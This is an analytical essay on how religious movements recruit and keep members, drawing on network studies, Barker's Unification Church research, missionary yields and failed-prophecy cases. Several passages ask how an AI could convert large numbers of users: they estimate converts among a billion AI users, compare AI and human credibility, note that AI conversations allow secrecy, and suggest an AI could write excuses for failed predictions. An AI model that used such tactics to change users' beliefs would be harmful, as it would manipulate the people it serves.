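In another study from 1980, Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared how several movements recruited. *Networks and Religion: Ties That Bind* reports that all but one had recruited more than half their members through friends or family, and some more than 90 percent. The exception was Hare Krishna, which required members to cut ties with outsiders. That left them no friends to recruit, so they approached strangers in public places.

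However, Greil and Rudy list Hare Krishna among the groups in which recruits formed bonds and spent a great deal of time with other members. They also cite an observation that some people may have committed to taking part long before they understood the teachings. So Hare Krishna is an exception to the rule that people join through existing friends, but it still fits the rule that they make friends in the group before they convert.

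Protestants in China had a different reason to approach strangers. The state forbade public preaching, and the media rarely mentioned religion. Vala and O'Brien (2007), in *Attraction without networks*, describe how members of unregistered churches went door to door in the countryside, staged performances with religious messages in the cities, and started conversations wherever it seemed safe. They conclude that networks sometimes matter less than sociologists think, "at least at first", and that bonds can result from recruitment as well as be a precondition for it.

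Everton contrasts this with a 2015 finding by Stark and Xiuhua Wang that 90 percent of rural Chinese Christians first encountered Christianity through family members, neighbours or acquaintances. Stark and Wang did not address Vala and O'Brien directly, and the two findings may be compatible. Vala and O'Brien show that churches can recruit strangers, but not how many converts come that way. Also, an evangelist who visits a home in a village may well be a neighbour, so one researcher could record the visit as an approach to a stranger and another as a personal tie.

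David Smilde's research on evangelicals in Venezuela raises a different doubt, about how ties work when they exist. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* describes two rival theses: scholars of political movements stress the dense networks through which people join, whereas sociologists of religion stress "structural availability", meaning that a person has few ties to hold them back. In both accounts, people tend to go along with whoever is close to them. In a 2005 study summarised on Tulane University's *David Smilde* page, Smilde found this incomplete. Ties often influenced people who had little or no direct contact with the believer and little wish to fit in with them. Having few other ties left people free to convert, but it also left them without support, which gave them a reason to look for something new.

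Missio Nexus' *Reason to Believe*, a review of Smilde's book on conversion, describes two men in Caracas, Jorge and Aurelio. Both had an equal need to overcome problems in their lives, but only Jorge converted. Smilde argues that men convert when evangelical relatives inspire them to seek change, and when distance or conflict has weakened their ties to a Catholic family. A man might hear, for example, that a cousin has stopped drinking and gone back to his wife, even if the cousin never visits him, argues with him or knows that he is interested.

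Smilde found that where people stood in a network strongly affected whether they converted, but that problems in their own lives also played a part. A few people had clearly chosen their position in the network themselves, so their ties may have come partly from an interest in the religion.

### What a tie does

Snow and Phillips suggest that a bond with a member makes people aware of the movement, makes its message more credible, and puts pressure on them to take it seriously. A leaflet from a stranger can do the first of these.

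Credibility is harder for an AI to acquire. We trust friends partly because we remember how their past advice turned out, and an AI could build a similar record by giving good advice on other subjects. But friends also have something to lose. A Mormon who misleads a neighbour about the church has to keep living next door, whereas an AI faces no such awkwardness, though the company that runs it might.

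A believer can also serve as an example, as Jorge's relatives did. This role does require a human, because only someone who has lived a human life can show what the religion did to it. An AI could tell a man about a thousand drinkers who reformed, but he would have to take its word for it, whereas he can see for himself how his cousin has changed. Poulsen makes a similar point about church members in the room, who can tell a newcomer how the church has affected someone similar to that newcomer.

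Enjoying a group's company can draw people in before they believe its message. Miss Lee had joined the group in Korea while recovering from a long illness, and she compared being among its members to coming out of a stuffy room into fresh air. She recalled that at the time she "could not agree with the message intellectually". Conversation was part of what she enjoyed, and experiments could test whether an AI's conversation can have the same effect. But she also lived in the founder's house because she enjoyed his company, and converts in California got housemates, shared meals and work to do together. An AI could only bring together people who would provide these things for each other.

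Ties also make disagreement risky. Everton argues that people conform when they might lose someone they care about, and that those with no close ties have little to lose. As an example, he cites Christopher Ellison and Darren Sherkat's study of Black churchgoers in the United States. In the rural South, where respectability had long depended on the church, 41 percent attended a few times a month, compared with 21 percent outside the South. Ellison and Sherkat had predicted this pattern, on the theory that reluctant people would go just often enough to keep their standing. Southerners who saw their friends more often also went to church more, but this was not true elsewhere. How often people see their friends is a crude measure of pressure, as Everton concedes, and the regions differ in other ways. But if the theory is right, knowing that neighbours would notice their absence could bring people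 to church without persuading them of anything. An AI can't put this kind of pressure on someone who talks to it in private, unless other people learn what was said.

The same pressure can work against a recruiter. The student in California left the Divine Precepts because of his wife. Many converts had nobody close enough to stop them, and others kept quiet until they had made up their minds. One German immigrant, who was strongly attached to his mother, wrote to her about his new faith only months after accepting it, and she disowned him. Private conversations with an AI would make such secrecy easy. But the German convert still had a group of fellow believers, which someone whom an AI had converted alone would lack.

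## How many of the people approached ever join

Most people whom a movement approaches never join it. The share who do is hard to establish, because missionaries keep better records of the people they baptise than of those who turn them away. One of the fullest counts comes from London. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011), Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, describes following more than a thousand people who agreed in 1979 to attend a residential workshop run by the Unification Church, the group that Lofland and Stark had called the Divine Precepts. By 1979 the church was famous for supposedly brainwashing its recruits.

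### A thousand guests in London

Barker got access through a young member of the Unification Church. He complained that another sociologist was about to lecture on the movement, relying on the press and one disaffected ex-member. She answered that the movement didn't let researchers in, and he asked whether she would do a study if it did. Agreeing terms took about two years. She insisted on independent funding and on a complete list of British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also used questionnaires and lived in the group's centres for days or weeks at a time. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists samples of 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend one.

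According to *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's (1984) review of Barker's book on the study, the members who ran the workshops never left a guest alone, smothered everyone with affection and held back important facts about the church.

Even so, 90 percent of the guests did not join, and most of those who did had left voluntarily within two years. Sources differ on the figures in between. Barker gave one set in a 1989 handbook, which Bob and Gretchen Passantino cited in an article excerpted in the online source collection *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*. Sexton took his figures from the 1984 book. The economist Laurence Iannaccone cites the same book in *The Market for Martyrs* (2006) but gives a third set.

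| Outcome | *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* | Sexton | Iannaccone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined for more than a week | 8% | 10% | Under 25% |
| Full-time members after one year | – | – | 5% |
| Still members after two years | Under 4% | 4% | – |

The 8 percent and 10 percent figures are probably consistent. If 10 percent joined and a fifth of those left within days, 8 percent would have lasted more than a week, and Sexton may have merged the two steps. Iannaccone's figure of under 25 percent is odder. It is technically consistent with 8 percent, but he may have been counting people who went on to a longer course without joining. The versions give similar figures for later membership, with roughly 50 of every thousand guests full-time members after one year and slightly under 40 after two.

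The share is much smaller if we count everyone who visited one of the movement's centres, many of whom never went to a workshop. In the handbook, Barker estimated that at least 999 in 1,000 of the people who visited a centre in 1979 were outside the movement by the mid-1980s. Those visitors were presumably a small fraction of the people members stopped in the street.

The movement therefore stayed small, though many people thought it was large. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, indignant listeners called in, including the chairman of a campaign group, who knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, since hundreds could have joined and most of them left. Students in British Columbia told her that their province had hundreds of members too, but there were only four, and she needed a couple of days to find them. In *The Unification Church*,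 Barker (2018) thinks total Western membership probably never exceeded a few thousand in the late 1970s and 1980s.

### The brainwashing dispute

Barker wanted to know whether these people had chosen to join. Many parents were sure that they had not.

The journalist and CIA employee Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to English in the 1950s, translating it from Chinese (Kent and Lindquist, 2019, *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*). Writers used it to describe how Chinese and Korean communists extracted confessions from prisoners of war, who endured hunger, sleeplessness, threats of death and often torture. Edgar Schein, an expert on the Chinese programme, considered it a relative failure for the effort involved, even with these methods. In the 1970s the psychologist Margaret Singer and others revived the word for religious groups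 that used affection instead of force.

Parents could not explain why a graduate would give up a career to sell flowers in the street and marry a stranger chosen by the founder, so they concluded that someone had taken away their child's freedom to choose. Some paid tens of thousands of dollars to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped adult members and held them until they renounced their faith. The public grew more sympathetic to the parents' view after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, in Guyana.

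In *Religious Movements* (1986), Barker notes that support for the brainwashing explanation came mostly from psychologists and psychiatrists, while most sociologists rejected it, with a few exceptions on each side. Its supporters had rarely studied current members. They relied on ex-members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Deprogrammed ex-members condemned their old groups much more harshly than those who had left on their own.

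Many of the London guests never joined, and many of those who did later left, which contradicts campaigners' claims that the techniques were almost irresistible and irreversible. Barker adds that the American researcher Marc Galanter got remarkably similar results from 104 potential converts in the United States. Iannaccone reports that by the mid-1980s two scholarly associations, including the American Sociological Association, had agreed to put their names to a court brief against the brainwashing theory.

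Critics of the movement had some good replies. They said no responsible supporter of the theory had ever claimed that mind control worked on everybody. That seems fair, since a fraud that deceives one person in 25 is still a fraud. They also thought 4 percent was astonishingly high for so large a commitment. They estimated that about 1 percent of the crowd at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies answered his call to come forward, and those people then went home to their families and jobs, while the Unification Church's recruits became full-time missionaries.

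The comparison with Graham is somewhat unfair to him. A stadium crowd is more like the people who dropped in at a centre than the people who went away for a workshop, and Iannaccone puts the share of centre visitors still in the movement two years later at under one in 200. The workshop was also only the first stage, since recruits who stayed went on to live and work among members. But the critics were right that the recruits made a large commitment. They were total converts in Lofland and Stark's terms, and few organisations of any kind could get that much commitment from one guest in 25.

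Barker's count also can't show whether the flattery and constant company made any difference. To find that out, she would have needed to compare her guests with a similar group who heard the same doctrine without either.

Another reply was that London was the wrong place to look. The movement's most notorious recruiting ground was a farm at Boonville, in northern California, where the methods were more systematic and reportedly worked better. Recruiters in the area often hid who they were. The New York Review of Books quotes a recruit named Chris, who agreed to stay for another week and then signed a pledge for three. During that time nobody told him that the farm belonged to the Unification Church. He felt he had found "the warmth and free acceptance for which I had been searching". Sexton reports that 18 percent of American members realised whose church it was only after they had joined.

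How much better Boonville did is hard to say without a count of everyone who came. If American recruiters had been several times as effective overall, the United States should have had more members for its size. On Sexton's figures, about 2,000 full-time members in America and 500 in Britain, both countries had roughly nine for every million people. (American converts may have left sooner, or gone abroad as missionaries, so this is weak evidence.)

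Scholars disagreed partly about what "brainwashing" meant. Kent and Lindquist point out that the word was used both for a psychological condition and for a programme that a group runs, with harsh punishment, forced confessions, isolation and hard labour. Barker's figures are strong evidence against the idea that a skilled team can put almost anyone into such a condition within days, but we can't learn much from them about what a group can do to people who have already joined. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki was concerned with those people when he defended the concept in the late 1990s, pointing to how hard some groups made it for members to leave. He admitted that he could not prove brainwashing empirically, according to Charlotte Allen's *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* (1998).

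Scholars never settled the dispute, partly because those on both sides were testifying in court, and some accepted hospitality from the movements they studied.

### Hours and missionaries per convert

Large churches publish totals that allow a cruder estimate of the yield. Jehovah's Witnesses' *2023 Grand Totals* (2023) lists 1.79 billion hours of preaching and 269,517 baptisms in the year to August 2023, the last year for which the organisation published its hours. That is about 6,650 hours per baptism, or more than three years of full-time work. In an average month, 8.6 million Witnesses went out preaching, 32 for every person baptised that year.

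The Witnesses also teach interested people through regular Bible studies. In 2023 they held an average of 7.3 million studies a month, or 27 for each baptism during the year. By 2025 the ratio had fallen slightly to 25, based on Jehovah's Witnesses' *2025 Grand Totals* (2025). A student's chance of being baptised may have been lower than one in 27, because some students presumably gave up during the year and others took their places.

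Mormon missionaries seem far more productive. Church News (2026) reports a record 385,490 convert baptisms in 2025, which is about five for each of the church's 78,596 teaching missionaries. In 2011, the missionaries Poulsen studied in Brazil averaged 0.22 baptisms a week per pair, or nearly six a year per missionary. They taught about 90 lessons for every baptism.

If a missionary works 60 hours a week, five converts a year means about 600 hours per convert, less than a tenth of the Witnesses' figure. But the Witnesses' figure counts the hours ordinary members spend preaching, while the Mormon figure leaves out everything ordinary members do, including the evenings they spend at lessons.

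The Witnesses' baptisms also include people who grew up in the faith and didn't have to be found by knocking on doors. If half of those baptised in 2023 had Witness parents, each convert from outside would have taken about 13,300 hours. The Latter-day Saints report converts separately from members' young children, but they count converts at baptism, and some soon stop attending. In both churches, some of this year's work goes into people who will join in later years, and much of it goes into calling on people who aren't at home. The Witnesses' average of 6,650 hours per baptism therefore doesn't measure the time needed to change one person's mind.

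Telephoning strangers has a low yield as well. In the 1980s some American Protestants founded churches by calling thousands of households. Christianity Today's *Church Planters Dial up New Members* describes one in Huntington Beach, California, where more than 56,000 calls drew 502 people to the first Sunday service. An organiser said that attendance at first services averaged 1.2 to 1.3 percent of the number called. Both figures count everyone who came to a first service, whether or not they later joined the church.

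Yields can change quickly, though. The Latter-day Saints baptised just over 308,000 converts in 2024, about 50,000 more than in 2023, and the number rose by a quarter in 2025. The earlier peak was 330,877, in 1990. Church leaders credit God, but they also mention having more missionaries, focusing on basic doctrine, finding the right people to teach, and inviting them to a Sunday service in the first week. Extra missionaries could explain the whole 2025 rise only if their number had also grown by a quarter in one year. Church News reports increases of at least 20 percent in every region in early 2025, so a boom in one part of the world can't explain the rise. The early invitations might well have helped, given what Poulsen found about getting to know church members, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the other changes.

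### Four percent of a billion

More than a billion people now use AI. If an AI tried to convert a billion of them and matched the 4 percent rate of the London workshops, it would gain 40 million converts. Even if half of them later left, the remaining 20 million would outnumber the Latter-day Saints.

Barker's 4 percent figure applies to people who had agreed to go away with a religious group and hear its teachings, which someone asking a chatbot to translate a menu has not done. Barker also asked people what their ideal in life had been when they met the movement, and Sexton reports that the answer that best distinguished members from everyone else was "'Something' but did not know what". A workshop attracts such people, so they will make up a much smaller proportion of a chatbot's billion users.

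At most one in 1,000 visitors to the movement's centres remained by the mid-1980s. If we used that rate instead, a billion users would yield at most a million converts. Even that is probably too high, because people who walk into a religious centre are already more curious than most.

A small formula shows what the sum of 40 million takes for granted. Let *a* be the share of users who would agree to something like a workshop, *y* the yield among them, and *r* the yield among everyone else. Out of *N* users, the number of converts is

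*N* × [*a* × *y* + (1 − *a*) × *r*]

With *y* at 4 percent, this comes to 40 million converts if every user agrees to the workshop, or if the people who refuse convert as readily as the people who accept. If instead 1 percent agree, and one in 100,000 of the others converts anyway, there would be 400,000 converts among those who agreed and about 10,000 among the rest. If only one user in 1,000 agreed, the total would be about 50,000.

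I have no measured values to put in place of these invented ones, and they could be wrong in either direction.

The share who would agree could be higher than 1 percent. People turn down a workshop for practical reasons, such as having to work on Saturday, whereas an AI could talk to them for ten minutes at a time over a year. But the London recruits who stayed had a houseful of enthusiastic people to move in with. Even 410,000 converts would be around a hundred times the Unification Church's Western membership at its height.

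### Resistance or too few recruiters

Low yields could mean that most people don't want a new view of the world, or that nobody has spent enough time on them. The Witnesses' record gives some support to both explanations. *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly* (Stark and Iannaccone, 1997) lists the make-up of the Witness "labor force" among the possible reasons for the movement's growth, and with 8.6 million preachers the movement doesn't seem short of recruiters. Yet their 1.79 billion hours of preaching a year come to only about 13 minutes for each of the world's eight billion people, and few people would change their religion in that time, even if they were open to it.

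The Bible studies are better evidence of resistance, because the students get patient, personal teaching and most are still not baptised within the year. Poulsen's results are evidence against it. In his Brazilian mission, teaching more lessons was associated with more baptisms, but approaching more strangers was not. This suggests that the missionaries lacked teaching time, or members to bring along, more than they lacked people to approach.

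Resistance also varies widely between societies. Barker, in *New Religious Movements*, cites an estimate that between 10 and 20 percent of Japanese people follow a new religion, far more than in any Western country she discusses. Even there, the growth of Soka Gakkai, a Buddhist movement that claims several million followers, seemed to have levelled off when she wrote.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of persuasion to people who had not volunteered for it. Doing this for a cult would be unethical, but a church or a charity could do it with its own outreach. It could randomly assign households on a list to receive no contact, an offer of a single visit, or an offer of a weekly conversation for a year. Two years later, the researchers would count how many of the people in each group, including those who had refused at the door, were giving time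 or money.

They would also need to record how much conversation people accepted. If most households turned down the weekly visits, that would show a shortage of willing listeners, which extra recruiters would not fix. If people who accepted 50 hours joined no more often than people who accepted one, resistance would be the better explanation. But if the share who joined kept rising with the hours, understaffing would explain much of why missionaries convert so few people, and it would be worth adding a group that spent the same number of hours talking with an AI.

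## Why members leave and what makes them stay

New converts grew up with other beliefs and know the alternatives. Barker writes in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (2014) that they often leave as quickly as they joined, and that most of the London recruits she studied left within two years. Sociologists explain who stays partly by what members believe, but more by who else is in the group and what members would lose by leaving.

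### Relatives, friends and the edge of the group

Stark and Bainbridge published figures in 1980 on a doomsday group that had grown mainly along family lines. Everton reports how many of its members quit:

| Member's relatives in the group | Share who left |
|---|---|
| Direct kin of the leaders | 14% |
| Kin of the leaders' kin, such as in-laws | 25% |
| None | Two-thirds |

Stark and Bainbridge thought people with relatives inside stayed because leaving would have meant abandoning their families along with their faith. But a leader's brother probably also joined earlier than a stranger and had more say in what the group did, and either could have kept him there. Figures from one group can't separate these causes.

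The sociologists Popielarz and McPherson found a similar pattern in ordinary voluntary organisations, which lose members at their edges faster than those at their centre. People at the edge have fewer friends inside and more outside, so more rivals compete for their time and money.

One departure can also lead to others. Everton retells the story of a Seattle church whose founder, a Black pastor, spent a year recruiting for a racially mixed congregation. At the first public service, about half the members were white. The first few white members to leave said they felt like outsiders. Those who remained then had fewer friends in the church, which gave them less reason to stay, and within three years fewer than ten were left.

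A group can weaken members' outside ties instead of strengthening their ties to each other. Barker notes that new movements often draw sharp lines between the godly and the satanic, and between "them and us", which protect members from other views of the world. Weaker outside ties also leave members with fewer outside friends to recruit, as in Hare Krishna.

### Strict rules and the cost of leaving

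In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), Iannaccone argued that demanding rules help a church partly by driving people away. A congregation's singing, warmth and mutual help come from its members, and anyone can enjoy them while giving little. If too many people do that, the services become dull and committed members become discouraged. A ban on dancing or a required style of unusual dress puts off half-hearted members, who get too little from the church to accept the inconvenience. Such rules also make life outside the church less attractive, so the remaining members contribute more to the church.

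A church can look stronger just because its less committed members leave. Suppose that 30 members of a church of 100 give it ten hours a week and the other 70 give it one, for an average of 3.7 hours. If a new rule drives out 60 of the 70, the average among the remaining 40 rises to 7.75 hours, although nobody is doing more than before. Iannaccone expected the 40 to do more as well, since they would now be among people who cared as much as they did. To check this, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after a change in the rules.

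Sacrifice may also hold people more directly, because someone who gave up a career for a movement would have to admit on leaving that they gave it up for nothing. Zablocki, the defender of the brainwashing concept, wrote about such *exit costs*, meaning everything that discourages a member from leaving, including lost money, lost friends and a feeling of being unable to cope without the group. He saw indoctrination more as a way to keep members than to gain them, so it could work even on people who had joined freely.

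It is hard to measure how much the difficulty of leaving keeps members in a group, because someone who stays for ten years may be trapped or may simply like it there. Groups that are hard to leave can still lose many members. Jehovah's Witnesses shun baptised members who leave, yet in the Pew Research Center's 2014 survey of American religion, only 34 percent of adults who had grown up as Witnesses still were. Doubters have a reason to leave before baptism, because they then avoid being shunned. Among people who had grown up as Latter-day Saints, 64 percent remained in 2014 and 54 percent in Pew's next survey, in 2023 and 2024. These people were raised in their religion rather than choosing it, so the figures don't show how long converts stay. But a religion that loses two-thirds of its children has to keep recruiting to stay the same size.

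### The flood of December 1954

In *When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger, Riecken and Schachter argued that committed believers often stay in their religion after one of its predictions fails.

Suppose a man has given up his job because he believes that the world will end on Tuesday. On Wednesday the world is plainly still there, but he can't easily admit that he gave up his job for nothing. Festinger called the discomfort of holding ideas that clash *cognitive dissonance*. The man can reduce it by persuading other people, because a belief seems more likely to be true when many people share it. Believers should therefore recruit harder after a prediction fails than before. The three psychologists expected this only when five conditions were all met: the believers were deeply convinced, they had acted on the belief in ways that were hard to undo, the prediction was specific enough to fail, it undeniably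 failed, and the believers had each other for support.

They tested the idea on the Chicago flying-saucer group. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, was a housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She expected the flood on 21 December 1954. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The group practised a password for boarding the saucer, "I left my hat at home", and removed all metal from their clothes.

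No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin wrote down what became known as the Christmas message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning most reporters away now contacted the newspapers themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in case the saucers were late. The book treated this as the predicted burst of recruiting. It also implied that the early Christians had become so eager to spread their faith because the crucifixion had disappointed them.

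### What the sealed papers showed

According to Lyman's *How scientists misled the world about faith*, Festinger's family gave his papers to the University of Michigan but had them sealed for 70 years. When the seal expired, Kelly compared the researchers' notes with their book.

Martin had been writing down instructions from her aliens to "spread the news" since the spring, although the book's argument required the group to have done little recruiting before the flood was due. The book reported that apparently nobody had published Charles Laughead's first letter about the prophecy, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* had printed it in September, along with his announcement of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Before the flood date, Laughead also told five visiting boys that only 144,000 people would be saved: "You see, that's pretty select, isn't it?" In their own notes, Festinger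 and Schachter called the session "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

Kelly also found that the book classified similar events differently. In early December, a man came to the door selling cemetery plots, and Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book included this in its account of the period when the group supposedly did little recruiting. On 18 December, after a first rescue failed to happen, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book used this to show how much energy the group now put into recruiting.

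Afterwards the group fell apart. A paid observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw nobody in charge and no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. They compiled her teachings into 24 volumes, none of which describes or defends the flood prophecy or the Christmas message. Her later disciples wrote that they knew very little about those years. Kelly infers that nobody from 1954 was still with her.

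Festinger's accounts differ on how much the group had believed in the first place. According to the 1956 book, 33 people attended the meetings in Michigan, and only eight of them were heavily committed. A year later, Festinger wrote that the group had 25 to 30 members who "believed completely".

The book's most vivid evidence of persistence is a speech Charles Laughead gave on the night the saucers failed to come. He said he had "cut every bridge" and could not "afford to doubt". He seems to be describing his own exit costs, in Zablocki's sense. But Riecken had just feigned doubts and asked Laughead for help with them, and Laughead might not have made the speech otherwise.

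Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the researchers intentionally misled readers. His evidence about recruiting before the flood date is very strong, because much of it comes from their own notes. His evidence about belief is weaker. Martin and the Laugheads stopped promoting the prophecy, but people can go on believing something they no longer mention, and the real names of most other followers remain unknown. Martin and the Laugheads were also in trouble with the authorities. Martin fled Chicago under threat of confinement in a mental hospital, and a court took custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter. The 1956 book blamed these troubles for ending the movement, and they must have contributed.

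In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas accepts that the researchers behaved badly but thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. He points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and he doubts that a flawed study does much damage to the general idea of cognitive dissonance. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already objected that scholars were judging Festinger's theory only by whether believers recruited others.

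Kelly's article answers the point about UFOs. When the preacher William Miller wrongly predicted Christ's return in the 1840s, Festinger and his colleagues didn't expect his followers to give up Christianity, only Miller's version of it. By the same standard, Martin's followers could keep believing in aliens, and only belief in her flood would count as persistence. That is a fair test of the book, but a person can drop a prediction and keep nearly all their other beliefs. Martin lost her congregation, but she and the Laugheads went on to study alien messages together in Latin America. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, quotes a message that Martin issued three decades after the flood date, again warning of fires and floods.

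### Whether groups survive a failed prophecy

Melton had rejected the claim about recruiting long before Kelly opened the papers, because nobody had replicated it. But he also thought that a failed prediction tends to strengthen a religious group. He argued that outsiders pay too much attention to the prediction, while members also have a whole picture of the world, rituals and friends in the group, which they use to repair the damage. They usually decide that the event happened invisibly, which Melton calls *spiritualisation*. They also meet to pray, sing and comfort each other, which he calls *reaffirmation*.

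His best example comes from Miller's followers, who gathered on 22 October 1844 to meet Christ. One group waited in Hiram Edson's barn in Port Gibson, New York. At dawn some went home. Edson prayed with the others, and then they set out to encourage fellow believers nearby. On the way he concluded that Christ had entered the inner room of a temple in heaven instead of coming down to earth. The Seventh-day Adventists, who now number in the millions, grew out of this idea.

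Melton also describes a Pentecostal group that Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied around 1960. About 135 members spent 42 days in fallout shelters, waiting for a nuclear war. When they came out, their leader asked, "Did you have victory?" and they answered that they had. They decided that God had been testing them and made no extra effort to recruit. In an influential 1999 review, Lorne Dawson agreed with Melton that many groups survive such disappointments.

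In his companion article, Kelly argues that the groups in the published cases most often came to an end. Melton and Dawson had both counted Martin's group as a survivor when it had not survived, and Dawson had also included a Canadian group that his own source described as defunct. The two sides also seem to have different lengths of time in mind. Melton follows the shelter group for only a few weeks after it emerged, and nearly any group with a good leader might last that long.

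Kelly found that groups did better when they based a prediction on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they relied on a leader's private revelations or psychic powers. The difference between Edson and Martin suggests why. Edson could reopen the Bible, find a mistake in the interpretation and show it to others who already trusted the book, while Martin's followers had to rely on her word alone.

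Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues followed one group for much longer in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (1997). The group was a small offshoot of the Baha'i faith in Missoula, Montana, led by a chiropractor named Leland Jensen. On 29 April 1980 its members went into fallout shelters, expecting a nuclear war to kill a third of humanity within an hour. Balch and two students spent the night with them. The group met all five of Festinger's conditions, so according to his theory the members should have come out and recruited.

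Jensen urged members to teach as never before and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took any. Recruiting stopped, attendance at meetings dropped sharply, and the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded. Yet it took six months for anyone to defect, and people who left usually blamed arguments over doctrine or personal conflicts. None of the defectors the researchers spoke to stressed the failed prophecy. The failure may still have contributed, because a disillusioned member may have less patience with a quarrel.

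Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, made 19 more predictions by 1995 and behaved much as Festinger would have expected. They issued triumphant press releases after each failure, and Chase insisted they had made no mistake, "not even a teeny eeny one". Balch and colleagues counted seven kinds of excuse, including that God had granted a reprieve, that the disaster had happened spiritually, and that the date had been a prediction and not a prophecy.

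Ordinary members stopped taking the predicted dates seriously. In 1986, on the evening before Halley's comet was predicted to begin destroying the earth, they held a potluck dinner at which nobody mentioned the comet. They turned their attention to a choir, a television show and many committees. More of them left in the 1990s, but mainly over doctrine and because a new governing council interfered in their private lives. By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still put much emphasis on the predictions. The group's shared activities had apparently kept people in after they stopped caring about the dates, but later became a reason to leave.

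### Jehovah's Witnesses and 1975

The Witnesses have survived several failures on a far larger scale. In *Cavorting with the Devil*, Holden lists 1874, 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975 as years that the movement linked, more or less firmly, to Christ's second coming. The movement's own history on Watchtower's website says that some of these calculations led to "serious disappointments" and that attendance at meetings fell after 1925.

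The effects of the 1975 date are the best documented. Singelenberg's *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff* (1989) found that Dutch Witnesses preached much more in the years before 1975 and that their activity then fell by a similar amount. Christianity Today's *Jehovahs Witnesses Are Killer Cult Says Defector* reports that baptisms rose after each announcement of the end and dropped by a third in 1976. An earlier review by the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt, which Kelly cites, likewise found that failed predictions reduced the Witnesses' recruiting. These findings are the reverse of what Festinger and his colleagues predicted.

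The Witnesses recovered, and today they have millions of preachers. Holden and Kelly are therefore both right, one about the long run and the other about the years just after a failure. The movement had been through earlier failures, its dates rested on the Bible, and its members already met every week for study and preached together. It has also become more careful. Barker notes that it has made no specific predictions since 1975. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that the movement never understood prophecy as a forecast that can simply turn out wrong. *The Origins and Development of the Watch Tower Doctrine*, a thesis from Durham University, predicted that as Armageddon kept failing to arrive, the movement would put more emphasis on doctrines that events can't contradict and its members would turn over faster, but it would not collapse dramatically.

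### What keeps a belief going

A belief is fragile if it depends on something visible happening by a certain day. A persuader who wants converts to stay would do better to teach something like Edson's doctrine, because nobody can check who is in a temple in heaven. But a persuader who needs people to act by a deadline can't always avoid dates, and may have to accept that many followers will leave once the day has passed.

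A doctrine that nobody can disprove is not enough to keep a group together. Martin had such a doctrine within hours of her prophecy failing, and Jensen and Chase had seven kinds of excuse. An AI could easily write a new excuse for each disappointed believer. But in the groups that lasted, people also did things for each other. Edson and his friends visited others who had been disappointed, and the Missoula group kept eating together. Martin's followers had no routine like that, and within a week of the failure they were leaving her house to avoid the police.

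This work must continue for as long as the person is to remain a member. A missionary can convert someone in a few months, but whoever wants to keep the convert must provide company, or find others who will, for years.

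## A mathematical model of recruitment, saturation and loss

If converts recruit their friends, and those friends recruit theirs, a small movement can become very large. Rodney Stark, who had studied the Divine Precepts with Lofland, used this idea to estimate how fast Christianity spread through the Roman Empire. Psephizo's *How fast should the church grow?* sets out his arithmetic. Stark started with 1,000 Christians in the year 40, fewer than the Book of Acts implies, and assumed that their number grew by 40 percent a decade, or about 3.4 percent a year. That gives 7,530 Christians in the year 100, 6.3 million in 300 and 33.9 million in 350, when they would have made up 56.5 percent of an empire of 60 million.

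The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. The Ehrman Blog's *Playing with the Numbers of Christians* starts with about 20 followers soon after the crucifixion and ends with 6 million in 312, which requires growth of 56 percent a decade.

Evidence that Stark hadn't seen when he made his estimate later gave it some support. The classicist Roger Bagnall had worked out the Christian share of Egypt's population from the names in surviving papyri. In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, fitted a curve to Bagnall's figures and found it very close to Stark's. Figures from a list of pagan and Christian office-holders between 324 and 455 were later found to lie near the same curve. But nearly all the emperors of that period were Christians and could reward officials for converting, so friendship may not explain the later part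 of the curve.

Growth of 40 percent a decade can't continue for long once a religion is large. Two more decades at that rate after 350 would have produced 66 million Christians, more than the empire's population. Turchin's curve avoids this because growth slows as fewer pagans are left to convert.

Stark made a similar projection for the Mormons. According to *Testing Stark’s Thesis*, he calculated in 1984 that the church had grown by an average of 44 percent a decade since 1840. He projected more than 60 million members by 2080 if it grew by 30 percent a decade, and 265 million if it grew by 50 percent. In 1996 he could report that the church was ahead of his higher figure. Growth has slowed in every decade since, as the totals in Meridian Magazine's *The Church of Jesus Christ Statistical Report* show:

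| Decade | Growth in reported membership |
|---|---|
| 1985–1995 | More than 55% |
| 1995–2005 | About 34% |
| 2005–2015 | About 25% |
| 2015–2025 | About 15% |

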